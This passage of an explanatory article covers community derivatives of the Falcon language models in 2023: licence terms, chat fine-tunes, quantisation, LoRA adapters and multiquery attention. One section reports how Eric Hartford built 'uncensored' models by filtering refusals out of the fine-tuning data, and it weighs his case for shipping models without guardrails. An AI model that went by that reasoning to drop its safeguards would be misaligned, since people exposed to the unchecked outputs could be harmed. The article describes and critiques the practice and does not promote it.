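# Community fine-tunes and derivatives of the Falcon language models

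## The Falcon models and their first licence, May 2023

Falcon is a family of large language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. TII launched Falcon-40B, its first big public release, on 25 May 2023 and let anyone download it, along with the smaller Falcon-7B. That summer, volunteers and companies turned the two models into chatbots, compressed them to run on cheaper hardware and published the results, but most of this work then stopped. The licence determined what outsiders could do with the models, and TII replaced it within a week of the launch.

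A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code to run them. During training, a program feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A base model has had only this training. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers, and it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A derivative of Falcon is any model made from Falcon's weights, by fine-tuning or otherwise. Outsiders can make derivatives freely only if the developer publishes the weights, as TII did.

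Developers share most open models on the website Hugging Face. Each model there normally has a model card, a page where its maker describes the model, its training and its licence.

TII's model card for Falcon-7B, the smaller base model, lists 7 billion weights and 1,500 billion training tokens. About four fifths of the tokens came from RefinedWeb, TII's filtered collection of English web pages; the rest came from French web pages, books, online conversations, code and technical papers. Training took about two weeks in March 2023 on 384 A100 chips. The Falcon-40B card lists 40 billion weights but fewer tokens, 1,000 billion, with 7% from European web pages, mostly in German, Spanish and French. That run took two months on the same number of chips. Falcon-7B therefore had more than 200 training tokens per weight, compared with 25 for Falcon-40B.

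File size mattered to anyone planning a derivative. At two bytes per weight, Falcon-7B takes up 14 gigabytes and Falcon-40B takes up 80, consistent with TII's advice to have at least 16 gigabytes of memory for Falcon-7B and 85 to 100 for Falcon-40B. On both model cards, TII describes the model as "raw, pretrained" and recommends fine-tuning it before most uses. TII also published its own chat versions, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-40B-Instruct.

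TII promoted Falcon-40B as the best open model of the day, citing its first place on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Falcon-40B does less well on other measures. In *Falcon-40B*, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Falcon-40B scores 91 and the model Meta released in February 2023 scores 102. Epoch AI ranks Falcon-40B fourth of the ten models it tracks from that time, and 229th of 248 as of December 2026.

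TII presented the launch as open source, although the licence that came with the weights was considerably more restrictive than that term suggests. TII used the term in the headline of its announcement, *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B" Large Language Model* (2023), and the press repeated it. Warner (2023), in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, wrote of a decision to "freely give away AI technology". TII plainly wanted people to build on the model, and it offered computing power for training to those with exceptional proposals. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), the investment arm of TII's parent council would also back viable ideas.

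### License 1.0, clause by clause

TII (2023) released the weights under the TII Falcon LLM License 1.0. TII based the licence on Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but an introductory note warns that it differs from other "open source" licences. It covered six models by name: Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, their two instruct versions, and two research models, Falcon-RW-1B and Falcon-RW-7B.

Much of the licence, including sections 2, 3 and 4.1, is close to Apache 2.0 word for word. Sections 2 and 3 gave every recipient a perpetual, worldwide copyright and patent licence to copy, modify and redistribute the models, free of charge except for commercial users. Section 4.1 required anyone who passed on a copy to include the licence, mark the files they had changed and keep existing notices. The differences that mattered to makers of derivatives are in sections 4.3, 5 and 8, and in two of the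 definitions.

Section 8 dealt with money. Commercial use meant any use with revenue "directly attributable" to the model, or, for a new use, a reasonable expectation of such revenue. Anyone who wanted to make commercial use of Falcon or of a derivative had to apply to TII in writing and get permission first. There was no lower limit. A two-person company hoping to earn $5,000 a year from a Falcon chatbot had to apply just as a bank would. Nor did TII bind itself to any deadline or standard for deciding. (It did promise, in section 5, not to "unreasonably withhold" approval of a reworded credit line, so the drafters knew how to write such a promise.)

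With the permission came a royalty rate, 10% unless TII set another. Once a year the commercial user had to report all revenue attributable to the model, "directly or indirectly", and pay the percentage on whatever exceeded $1 million:

royalty = 10% × (attributable revenue − $1,000,000)

A company with $3 million of such revenue owed 10% of the $2 million above the threshold, or $200,000, due within 30 days. A company with $900,000 owed nothing, but it still needed the permission and had to send TII its yearly accounts. Indirect revenue counted towards the royalty, although only direct revenue made a use commercial. A firm that sold one small Falcon feature inside a large product could have had a lengthy dispute with TII over which revenue to count.

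TII's own summary of the licence on the Falcon-7B card would have misled users who relied on it. According to the summary, which TII deleted in *Update license info to Apache 2.0*, commercial users were exempt from royalties below $1 million a year and should otherwise enter into an agreement with TII. It did not mention that they needed permission even below that threshold, so a small business relying on the card would have concluded that it could start without asking. *Falcon Ascends*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions the 10 percent fee above $1 million but omits the need for permission.

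Section 4.3 placed less noticed duties on non-commercial makers of derivatives. They had to release their derivatives under the unmodified License 1.0, a condition lawyers call share-alike, and supply them in both "source" and "object" form. In ordinary software, source is the code that programmers write and object is the program that a computer runs. TII extended both terms, so that object form included a trained model and source included the training datasets. Anyone who published such a fine-tune therefore also had to publish the fine-tuning data, or at least link to a free download. The same clause exempted TII from this requirement by allowing Falcon itself to be distributed "in Object form" only.

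These duties did not apply to commercial users. Once TII had granted them permission, section 4.2 let them set their own terms for their modifications, and no clause required them to hand over data. TII had invited the community to build on the models, so it seems odd that hobbyists had to disclose more than paying companies did.

Section 5 of the licence required anyone making a public statement about a derivative to prominently include its name, followed by the words "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". TII could also make reasonable requests about the phrasing and prominence of the credit.

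License 1.0 defined derivative works broadly. The definition covered models made from Falcon's weights, as well as any machine learning model trained on the outputs of Falcon or of another derivative. If a researcher fine-tuned a different company's model on 50,000 answers from Falcon-40B-Instruct, the licence would apply to the result even though it contained none of Falcon's weights. It would also apply to any model trained on that model's answers, and so on indefinitely. It is hard to see how TII could have enforced this, because text from one chatbot looks much like text from another, but a careful company would still have had to worry about it.

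The definition also excluded works that "remain separable" from Falcon. This exception would probably have made little difference to adapters, which are small files of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. Even if adapters counted as separable, section 4.3 covered "modifications" as well as derivative works.

Suppose a volunteer fine-tuned Falcon-7B on 10,000 conversations in the last days of May 2023, uploaded the result and ran a free public demo. She had no revenue, so she owed TII no royalty and needed no permission. She did have to put License 1.0 on her model, enclose a copy, mark her changes and base her copyright notice on TII's. The demo alone would have triggered these duties, because making a derivative available to third parties "via any means" counted as distribution. She also had to let users download the conversations for free, and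 to include the sentence TII required on her model card and in every public post about the model. If she had no right to republish the conversations, for example because they were private chats or came from a dataset with its own restrictions, her only lawful option was to keep the model to herself. A company that wanted to put her model into a paid product had to ask TII, regardless of her wishes.

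For hobbyists, then, the clause on data was heavier than the one on royalties, which would have touched almost none of them.

The permission rule alone stops License 1.0 from being open source under the usual definition, which does not allow a licence to restrict commercial use. On the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, the title of one thread accuses TII of "pretending to have 'Open Source'". The thread reproduces TII's licence of May 2023, and the title is a fair criticism of that licence. But the thread's last post dates from 22 January 2025, some twenty months after TII had dropped the licence, and nothing connects the thread with that decision.

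### The switch to Apache 2.0

On 31 May 2023, six days after the launch, TII moved Falcon to Apache 2.0. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII gave a vague reason for the change, "global demand for inclusive access to AI", and named no critics or companies that had objected to the terms. The announcement focused on the royalties, although the change also removed the permission rule, the share-alike rule and the duty to publish data.

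TII dates the licence change to 31 May, and the edit logs on Hugging Face support this date. Some accounts, including noze's company blog post *Falcon*, put it in June. The mistake may come from late reporting, since the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried TII's announcement only on 6 June, in *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40b Is Now Royalty-free* (2023).

The announcement mentions only Falcon-40B, but those logs also record licence changes for the other models. On 31 May a Hugging Face employee, julien-c (2023), in *license*, changed Falcon-40B's licence label from TII's licence to Apache 2.0, and TII rewrote the model's card the same day, according to its *falcon-40b README.md Commit History* (2023). For Falcon-7B, TII's *falcon-7b Commit History* (2023) records a new card and the deletion of the old licence file on 31 May. TII's *falcon-40b-instruct Commit History* (2023)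 and *falcon-rw-7b Commit History* (2023) record the same changes on the same day. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, TII changed the card on 31 May and deleted the old licence file on 1 June, according to its *falcon-7b-instruct Commit History* (2023). TII removed the old licence from the last of the six models, Falcon-RW-1B, in an edit titled *Update license information*.

SPDX's public catalogue of software licences includes the full text of the new licence, *Apache License 2.0* (2004). It compares with License 1.0 as follows.

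| Matter | License 1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Only with TII's written permission | Open to everyone |
| Royalty | 10% by default, on yearly revenue above $1 million | None |
| Licence on a non-commercial derivative | License 1.0, unmodified | The maker's choice |
| Data behind a non-commercial fine-tune | Free download for users | No duty to publish |
| Credit to TII | A set sentence in every public statement | Existing notices stay in place |
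| Models trained on Falcon's outputs | Derivative works | No such clause |
| Copy of the licence, notice of changes | Yes | Yes |

TII's new wording on the cards, "without any royalties or restrictions", is slightly overstated, because the last row of the table still applied. The volunteer with her 10,000 conversations still had to enclose a copy of Apache 2.0, keep TII's notices and mark the files she had changed. She could keep the data private, charge for the model or put a stricter licence on her own version. The cards list some uses as out of scope, including "irresponsible or harmful" ones, but this is only advice from TII, since Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses.

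Once TII had released the weights under Apache 2.0, it could not withdraw the licence for them. Section 2 makes the copyright licence perpetual, royalty-free and irrevocable, and the copyright owner grants it directly to each recipient. Someone who copied Falcon-7B from a friend therefore had the same rights from TII as someone who downloaded it from TII's page. Every recipient could also pass on further copies, so deleting the files from Hugging Face would not have ended the supply. The only termination provision, in section 3, covers patents. Anyone who sues, alleging that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for it but keeps the copyright licence. Anyone who redistributes the model must still meet the few conditions in section 4.

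License 1.0 also used the word "irrevocable", but the licence it granted was subject to section 8, under which a business had no right to earn money from Falcon until TII agreed. Apache 2.0 removed that condition, which made an irrevocable licence useful to companies.

None of this restricted how TII could license later models. In the discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, one user supposed that a later model based on Falcon-40B would have to keep the Apache licence. Another correctly replied that Apache 2.0 has no share-alike rule and that TII could license new models as it pleased. In September 2023, TII released Falcon 180B under a licence that, as Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* points out, again falls short of the open-source definition.

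## Chat models fine-tuned from Falcon, June 2023

TII released the first chat versions of Falcon, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-40B-Instruct, alongside the base models. Community chatbots had to improve on these official versions. TII made them by supervised fine-tuning, or training on example prompts paired with the desired answers.

According to its model card, TII fine-tuned the larger model, *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, on 150 million tokens from a collection of conversations called Baize, mixed with 5% RefinedWeb. TII does not explain why it included the web text, but developers often add some of the original training data so that a model keeps its general skills while it learns to chat. TII fine-tuned the smaller model, *falcon-7b-instruct*, on a more varied mixture of 250 million tokens: 65% from Baize, 25% from GPT4All, 5% from GPTeacher and 5% from RefinedWeb. GPT4All and GPTeacher are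 collections of instructions with answers from OpenAI's models.

The Baize conversations came from ChatGPT too. For *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) took about 55,000 questions each from Quora and Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to write both sides of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, continuing until the person had nothing more to ask. Because one request produced a whole conversation, all 111,500 cost only about $100, but the assistant's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's usual ones. For a later version, the team generated those answers one at a time, and the average response on the Quora questions became about four times as long. TII probably used the first version, with the shorter answers, because it links to a project page whose conversations match that version.

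A model fine-tuned on the Baize data learns to imitate ChatGPT, including its refusals, and Xu and colleagues relied on this for much of their own chatbot's safety. They noted that Falcon-40B-Instruct ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard on 23 June 2023, and took this as evidence that their data worked. The evidence is weak, because Falcon-40B had already topped the leaderboard at launch without any Baize data.

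On both model cards, TII warns that an instruct model "may not be ideal for further finetuning" and recommends starting from the base model. TII gives no reason. The likely reason is that further fine-tuning has to work against the conversational format, style and refusals an instruct model has already learned.

### OpenAssistant's two recipes

OpenAssistant, which fine-tuned its chat models from the Falcon base models, was a volunteer project to collect training conversations written by people, because language models had generated most open datasets. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. Some wrote prompts, some replied as the assistant, and others ranked the replies. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

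The project fine-tuned Falcon-40B in two ways and ended each model's name with the number of training steps. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once.

OpenAssistant trained falcon-40b-sft-top1-560 only on the conversations with the best-ranked replies. *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model* lists a batch size of 144 and about 7.5 epochs, or passes through the data. At that batch size, 560 steps cover 80,640 examples, so the set must have held about 10,750 conversations. A model that sees so few examples so often may start to memorise them. OpenAssistant used dropout at a rate of 0.3, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and makes memorising harder.

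The other model, falcon-40b-sft-mix-1226, had a much larger and more varied dataset. The counts in OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT MIX Model* add up to 88,407 examples. About a third of them, 29,899, came from OpenAssistant, this time including the second-best replies. Another 16,963 came from Vicuna, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online, and 14,250 from Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote. The rest were 9,510 coding exercises from Code Alpaca, 9,434 questions about Wikipedia articles and 8,351 school mathematics problems.

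OpenAssistant does not state the total batch size for this run. It does list 18 examples per chip, the same as for top1-560, so the batch was again 144 if the project used the same number of chips. In that case:

1,226 × 144 ÷ 88,407 ≈ 2.0 epochs

OpenAssistant's training program saved a copy of the model every 613 steps, which is one epoch at the batch size used. The published copy is the second, from step 1,226, although OpenAssistant had allowed for up to eight epochs.

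Köpf and colleagues give scores for both models from an outside evaluation:

| Model | Average of seven standard tests | Elo rating in chat comparisons | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B (base) | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| top1-560 | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| mix-1226 | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The two recipes score almost the same on the standard tests. In the chat comparisons, top1-560 leads by 139 Elo points, which would normally mean winning about 69% of pairings. It also beats ChatGPT there, although ChatGPT scores eight times as high on programming. The win over ChatGPT is somewhat suspect because the rating builds on the Vicuna project's evaluation. When Xu and colleagues used that evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge, they found that it strongly favoured longer answers and whichever answer came first.

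Mix-1226 does better on the two tests with more definite tasks, perhaps because of its coding and mathematics examples. Köpf and colleagues conclude that the choice of data readily changes a model's character. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Mix-1226 was also trained with twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and for far fewer epochs.

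OpenAssistant fine-tuned Falcon-7B using the first recipe with small changes. *Open-Assistant Falcon 7B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model* describes training on 11,123 top-ranked conversations for eight epochs, with a batch size of 128 and a dropout of 0.2.

### The "uncensored" models

The developer Eric Hartford wanted a chatbot without the refusals that OpenAssistant and TII kept in theirs. He started from WizardLM, a set of instructions and answers, and removed the answers that contained what he calls "alignment / moralizing" in the card for his larger model, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b*. In practice, these were refusals, evasions and lectures. He trained Falcon-40B and Falcon-7B on the rest.

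The model's name misled some users. In max-fry's discussion thread, *Thank you for the amazing model!*, Hartford corrected a user who had called the model an uncensored Falcon. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse anything, so Falcon itself had no censorship to remove, and Hartford had only filtered the data.

Hartford explains his reasons in the essay *Uncensored Models*. He writes that most open chatbots refuse requests because their training data came from ChatGPT, and that outsiders cannot know all the reasons behind OpenAI's choices. He wants developers to choose their own alignment and add it separately, for example with a small adapter, and for that they need an instruct model with no alignment of its own. He also says that because he owns his computer, a program running on it should answer his question and not argue with him.

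Hartford concedes on the model card that the model "has no guardrails". Anyone can download it in this state, and many people will never add guardrails themselves. He argues that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they would be with a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car, and that publishing its output is the same as publishing one's own words.

This settles who is to blame, but not whether the model makes harm easier. Most countries also regulate guns and cars, so the comparison does not obviously favour free distribution. The argument that alignment can be added later is better, although Hartford neither supplied it with the models nor required it. In his favour, the extra danger was probably modest, because TII had already published base models without refusals, which others could fine-tune in hours. Like Hartford, TII told users of its instruct models to develop their own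 guardrails.

Few people were measuring how harmless these models were. *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, published in the newsletter Interconnects on 7 June 2023, observed that discussion of open models, with Falcon the latest example, concerned only how helpful they were. OpenAssistant's four scores also concerned only helpfulness.

### Two company models

H2O.ai, a software company, fine-tuned Falcon on OpenAssistant's conversations using its own program, H2O LLM Studio. Its model card, *h2ogpt-gm-oasst1-en-2048-falcon-40b-v1*, gives no test scores. In the card, the company invites readers to train their own models with the program. The card is labeled Apache 2.0 but also includes a disclaimer under which users agree not to promote hate speech, discrimination, harassment or illegal activities. H2O.ai reserves the right to change these terms without notice. Apache 2.0 allows such additions,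 but users who read only the label would have missed them.

Nomic AI trained GPT4All-Falcon, its Falcon-7B chatbot, on eight A100 chips for about 12 hours. *Model Card for GPT4All-Falcon* reports an average of 65.2 over seven standard tests, the same as for the base model. Scores rose from 73.6 to 77.6 on yes-or-no reading questions and fell from 71.0 to 67.9 on easy science questions. OpenAssistant's 40B models gained about two points on the same seven tests. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which a short fine-tune hardly changes, and give little idea of whether a model has become pleasant to talk to.

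### What Apache 2.0 did not cover

TII's change of licence settled what makers of derivatives could do with Falcon's weights but did not affect their rights to the fine-tuning data, much of which belonged to other people or came from OpenAI's models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Output from OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Baize, RefinedWeb | Yes |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Baize, GPT4All, GPTeacher, RefinedWeb | Yes |
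| OpenAssistant top1-560 | OpenAssistant | Little or none |
| OpenAssistant mix-1226 | OpenAssistant, Vicuna, Code Alpaca, Dolly and others | Yes |
| WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon | Filtered WizardLM | Yes |
| H2O.ai's models | OpenAssistant | Little or none |
| GPT4All-Falcon | GPT4All-J | Yes |

("Little or none" is as far as one can go for OpenAssistant, because 8,576 of its messages are synthetic and some volunteers may have pasted in text from chatbots.)

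The clearest conflict is in TII's own models. Xu and colleagues released the Baize conversations under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use. Commercial use of the data is "strictly prohibited", according to the project's page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *project-baize/baize-chatbot*. TII nevertheless offered both instruct models for commercial use under Apache 2.0. The Baize team does not seem to have minded, since it proudly lists the two models on the same page as built on its data.

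OpenAI's 2023 terms also barred customers from using output to develop models that competed with OpenAI's. The terms were a contract with those customers, so they bound the people who had generated a dataset more clearly than those who later downloaded it. Vicuna's conversations came from a public sharing site, and Xu and colleagues warn that the conversations may contain sensitive personal information and that the users may own the copyright.

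It was legally unclear whether any of this made the Apache labels wrong. A model's weights are not a copy of its training data in the ordinary sense, and a restriction on the data does not automatically apply to them. But that argument was awkward for TII to make, because under its own License 1.0 any model trained on Falcon's output had counted as a derivative of Falcon. By the same logic, Falcon-40B-Instruct would have been a derivative of ChatGPT.

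A company choosing a chatbot in June 2023 had to bear the risk of infringement itself, because Apache 2.0 includes no warranty that a work infringes nobody's rights. The safer choices were to fine-tune a base model on the company's own data or to use a model built only on OpenAssistant's conversations. However, Köpf and colleagues recommended their OpenAssistant models for academic research only, because of concerns about safety and bias.

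### Did the licence switch set off this work?

Most of these models appeared within a few days of 31 May, when TII adopted Apache 2.0. Hartford uploaded his uncensored 7B model on 1 June (Cognitive Computations, *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b*, 2023). H2O.ai added the cards for two Falcon-7B models the same day, according to their edit logs (*h2ogpt-gm-oasst1-en-2048-falcon-7b*, 2023; *h2ogpt-gm-oasst1-en-2048-falcon-7b-v2*, 2023). GPT4All-Falcon followed on 2 June (Nomic AI, *gpt4all-falcon*, 2023). OpenAssistant uploaded the weights for top1-560 on 2 June and kept editing the card until 6 June (OpenAssistant, *falcon-40b-sft-top1-560*, 2023). Its 7B model came on 5 June (OpenAssistant, *falcon-7b-sft-top1-696*, 2023).

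Hartford published a Falcon model before the licence changed, although the sequence suggests that the new licence prompted much of the other work. The log for Cognitive Computations' *samantha-falcon-7b* (2023) shows that he uploaded Samantha, a companion chatbot, on 30 May. According to Cognitive Computations' *Meet Samantha*, he trained Falcon-7B on 6,000 conversations in one hour on four A100 chips. He included the old License 1.0, warned users about the royalties and made the dataset public.

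Hartford's model card still has the royalty warning. In a request titled *Please change*, the user maddes8cht asked him to remove it and said he had already relabelled his own quantised copy as Apache 2.0. The relabelling was slightly premature because TII had relicensed its own weights, but Hartford's changes remained under License 1.0 until he chose to relicense them.

Developers also had very little time to publish under the old licence. TII prepared the Falcon-40B card for public release on 26 May, five days before the licence changed, so a project that needed a week would have finished after the change. At least one other person, TheBloke, seems to have started early, since the quantised copy in *Falcon-40B-Instruct GPTQ* reproduces TII's card with the old licence. Upload dates also cannot show when training began. Nomic AI's 12-hour run could have fitted between the announcement and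 the upload, while OpenAssistant may well have begun its 40B run before the licence changed.

OpenAssistant would probably have fine-tuned Falcon even under License 1.0. Köpf and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, whose licence prohibited all commercial use, and they had already published their own conversation data, so the duty to publish data would have added little burden.

The evidence that the licence mattered is stronger for the companies. Before TII published Falcon's weights, Nomic AI had built a chatbot on GPT-J, an older Apache-licensed model, and *GPT4All-J* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) presents the move away from LLaMA's licence as one of its advances. A company with that priority had good reason to wait for TII to adopt Apache 2.0 before building on Falcon, or at least before releasing a finished model.

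## Adapters and quantised copies, June to September 2023

Falcon-40B's Apache 2.0 licence was of little use to people whose computers could not hold the model. The model takes up 80 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the best gaming graphics cards of 2023 had 24 GB of memory. Volunteers therefore published quantised copies, which store the weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy takes up about 20 GB plus some overhead. Volunteers also published adapters, which take far less memory to train than full fine-tunes.

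### Quantisation

To quantise a model, a program groups the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to one of a few values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. Several formats in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, store a small whole number q for each weight and two numbers, a and b, that the whole block shares. When the model runs, the computer works out each weight x again:

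x = a × q + b

Suppose a block has a = 0.01 and b = −0.08. The 16 values then run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. The program stores a weight of 0.033 as q = 11, which converts back to 0.03. Smaller blocks usually allow finer steps, because one extreme weight widens the range for fewer others, but they require storing more values of a and b.

TheBloke, a volunteer who quantised many open models, offered TII's larger chat model in six sizes in *Falcon 40B-Instruct GGML*:

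| Bits per weight | File size | Memory needed without a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.74 GB | 16.24 GB |
| 3 | 17.98 GB | 20.48 GB |
| 4 | 23.54 GB | 26.04 GB |
| 5 | 28.77 GB | 31.27 GB |
| 6 | 34.33 GB | 36.83 GB |
| 8 | 44.46 GB | 46.96 GB |

The 4-bit file is larger than 20 GB partly because of the shared numbers and partly because Falcon-40B has almost 42 billion weights rather than 40 billion. TheBloke describes the 8-bit copy as almost indistinguishable from the 16-bit original but gives no test scores for any of the six copies, so users had to find out for themselves how much quality they lost at 2 or 3 bits.

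### LoRA and QLoRA

Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model. For every weight it adjusts, the training program must also store a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, and usually two running averages of past gradients. Raschka's *Finetuning Falcon LLMs More Efficiently With LoRA and Adapters* reports that fine-tuning all of Falcon-7B, which takes up only 14 GB, required about 240 GB across six A100 chips.

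LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is small, often between 8 and 64. The program therefore trains r × (m + n) weights instead of m × n. The method relies on the assumption that the change a fine-tune makes to the model is simple enough for a product of two thin matrices to capture most of it.

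With LoRA at rank 8, Raschka trained 3.5 million weights instead of 7.2 billion. Training needed only one GPU, with about 16 GB of memory in use, and was about nine times as fast. He did not compare the quality of the results in detail and relied on the original papers on these methods, which found little or no loss. The extra matrices slowed the model to 21 tokens a second in his test, but adding BA to W once and keeping the sum brings the speed back above 28.

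QLoRA reduces the memory further by holding the fixed weights in 4-bit form. The program expands them to 16 bits for calculations and trains A and B at higher precision. Hugging Face added the method to Transformers, its widely used library for running and training models, in version 4.30.0 (*github huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*). AWS's *Interactively fine-tune Falcon-40B and other LLMs on Amazon SageMaker Studio notebooks* uses QLoRA to teach Falcon-40B to summarise chat messages on four mid-range A10G GPUs, training 0.26% of the weights.

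The GPU rental company Lambda measured the memory use and speed of fine-tuning Falcon-40B on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory. Its *Fine-tuning Falcon LLM 7B/40B* (2023) reports that the model at 4 bits takes about 27 GB to run and 62 GB to fine-tune. The chip processed 1.111 training examples a second at 4 bits but only 0.36 at 8 bits, so one pass through 10,000 such examples would take two and a half hours at 4 bits and almost eight at 8 bits. Lambda does not explain the difference, but the 8-bit method was probably slower because it picks out unusually large values and processes them separately at 16 bits. Eight A100s processed 8.705 examples a second at 4 bits, almost eight times as many as one.

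### The size of a Falcon adapter

In July 2023 the Hugging Face user maidacundo uploaded *falcon_qlora_sql_r64*, an adapter that teaches Falcon-7B to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The "r64" in the name stands for rank 64. Each of Falcon-7B's 32 layers has an attention matrix that takes in 4,544 numbers and puts out 4,672. A rank-64 adapter for that matrix has:

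64 × (4,544 + 4,672) = 589,824 weights per layer

589,824 × 32 = 18,874,368 weights in all

At 32 bits, or four bytes, per weight, this comes to 75.5 MB, which is exactly the size of maidacundo's file. The file listing also shows that the weights are 32-bit numbers. The match implies that maidacundo adapted only this one matrix in each layer, since including the other attention matrix would have almost doubled the file. The same sum works for two more of maidacundo's adapters, *falcon_qlora_r2_sql_with_schema* and *falcon_40b_qlora_sql_r64*:

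| Base model | Rank | Attention matrix | Layers | Calculated size | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 64 | 4,544 × 4,672 | 32 | 75.5 MB | 75.5 MB |
| Falcon-7B | 2 | 4,544 × 4,672 | 32 | 2.36 MB | 2.38 MB |
| Falcon-40B | 64 | 8,192 × 9,216 | 60 | 267.4 MB | 267 MB |

The Falcon-7B download is 14.4 GB, about 190 times the size of its rank-64 adapter. Someone who already had the base model could collect dozens of adapters for different tasks and swap between them.

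The *falcon_qlora_sql* model card reports three training passes through Spider, a dataset of questions paired with SQL queries. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the reference queries, fell from 0.357 after 100 steps to 0.177 at the end. The loss does not measure how many of the model's queries would give the right answer. It is also unclear which version people downloaded, because the log entry for the published weights is "Training in progress, step 100". Maidacundo may have accidentally replaced the finished adapter with one from the start of another run.

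### Multiquery attention

The unusual figure of 4,672 comes from a design choice that reduced the computing resources needed to run Falcon. In an attention layer, the model computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query. Many units called heads do this in parallel. The computer keeps all the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

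In the ordinary design every head has its own keys and values. In multiquery attention, all the heads share one set. Falcon-7B has 71 query heads of 64 numbers each, which makes 4,544, plus one key and one value of 64 numbers each, which makes 4,672. At 16 bits, the stored data for each token therefore comes to:

2 × 64 numbers × 32 layers × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes

With 71 sets it would be 71 times as much, about 582 KB. For a conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest TII designed Falcon for, the total is 17 MB instead of 1.2 GB.

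This is a modest gain for one person at home, because the weights take up far more memory than the conversation. A company serving 50 full-length conversations at once, though, would need under 1 GB for the stored data instead of about 60 GB. Falcon-40B has eight sets of keys and values for its 128 query heads, so its saving is 16-fold.

### Running TII's own code

Falcon's design was new enough that Transformers could not run it at launch. TII supplied its own Python code with the weights, and users had to switch on an option called "trust remote code" to run it. This was a security risk, since such code can do anything on a computer that its user can, including reading private files. Makers of derivatives passed the code on. In *Eric Hartford's WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40B GPTQ*, TheBloke warned users about the option and explained that he had copied the two code files from TII's page,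 which meant that anyone using his copy had to trust him as well as TII.

Hugging Face did not add official support until September. Its engineer Matt, who posts as Rocketknight1, had prepared the change for Falcon-40B in *Move to in-library checkpoint*, but warned against merging it until the library was ready. TII merged it, and the development version of Transformers could soon run Falcon without TII's code. On 13 July, however, Matt proposed undoing the same change for Falcon-7B in *Revert in-library commit* (2023). Hugging Face soon moved both models back to TII's code, probably because its server software, Text Generation Inference (TGI), could not yet handle the new version. The notes for the next release, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.31.0*, include the entry "Remove Falcon docs for the release until TGI is ready".

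That release came out on 18 July and also added Meta's Llama 2. On 4 September, Matt (2023) described Falcon as "now fully supported" in *Add proper Falcon docs and conversion script*. Version 4.33.1, which a copy of the *release notes* (2023) dates to 6 September, lists it as a new model. People willing to install a development version could therefore use native support in July, but it reached an announced release only in September, more than three months after the launch. Falcon-40B's *Commit History* shows that Hugging Face later moved TII's models to the new code a second time, in edits marked "for real this time".

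This did not update the community's fine-tunes. Matt recommended that their makers convert them with a short script, and he expected the conversion to make them more stable and faster at generating text. If a maker had lost interest, the fine-tune still depended on the old code unless a user converted it.

### GPTQ and the block-size problem

GPTQ is a quantisation method used mainly for GPUs. It quantises a model layer by layer, using sample text to see which rounding errors matter, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. TheBloke's 4-bit GPTQ copy of Hartford's uncensored 40B model fitted on one large GPU, but he called it "experimental" and warned that it would be "VERY SLOW". Users had to run it with AutoGPTQ because ExLlama, a much faster program, supported only models with LLaMA's design. TheBloke advised users to compile AutoGPTQ themselves because the automatic installation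 had problems.

Falcon-7B had a further problem with llama.cpp's newer "K" quantisation types. These group weights into blocks of 256 along each row of a matrix, and most of Falcon-7B's rows are 4,544 weights long:

4,544 ÷ 256 = 17.75

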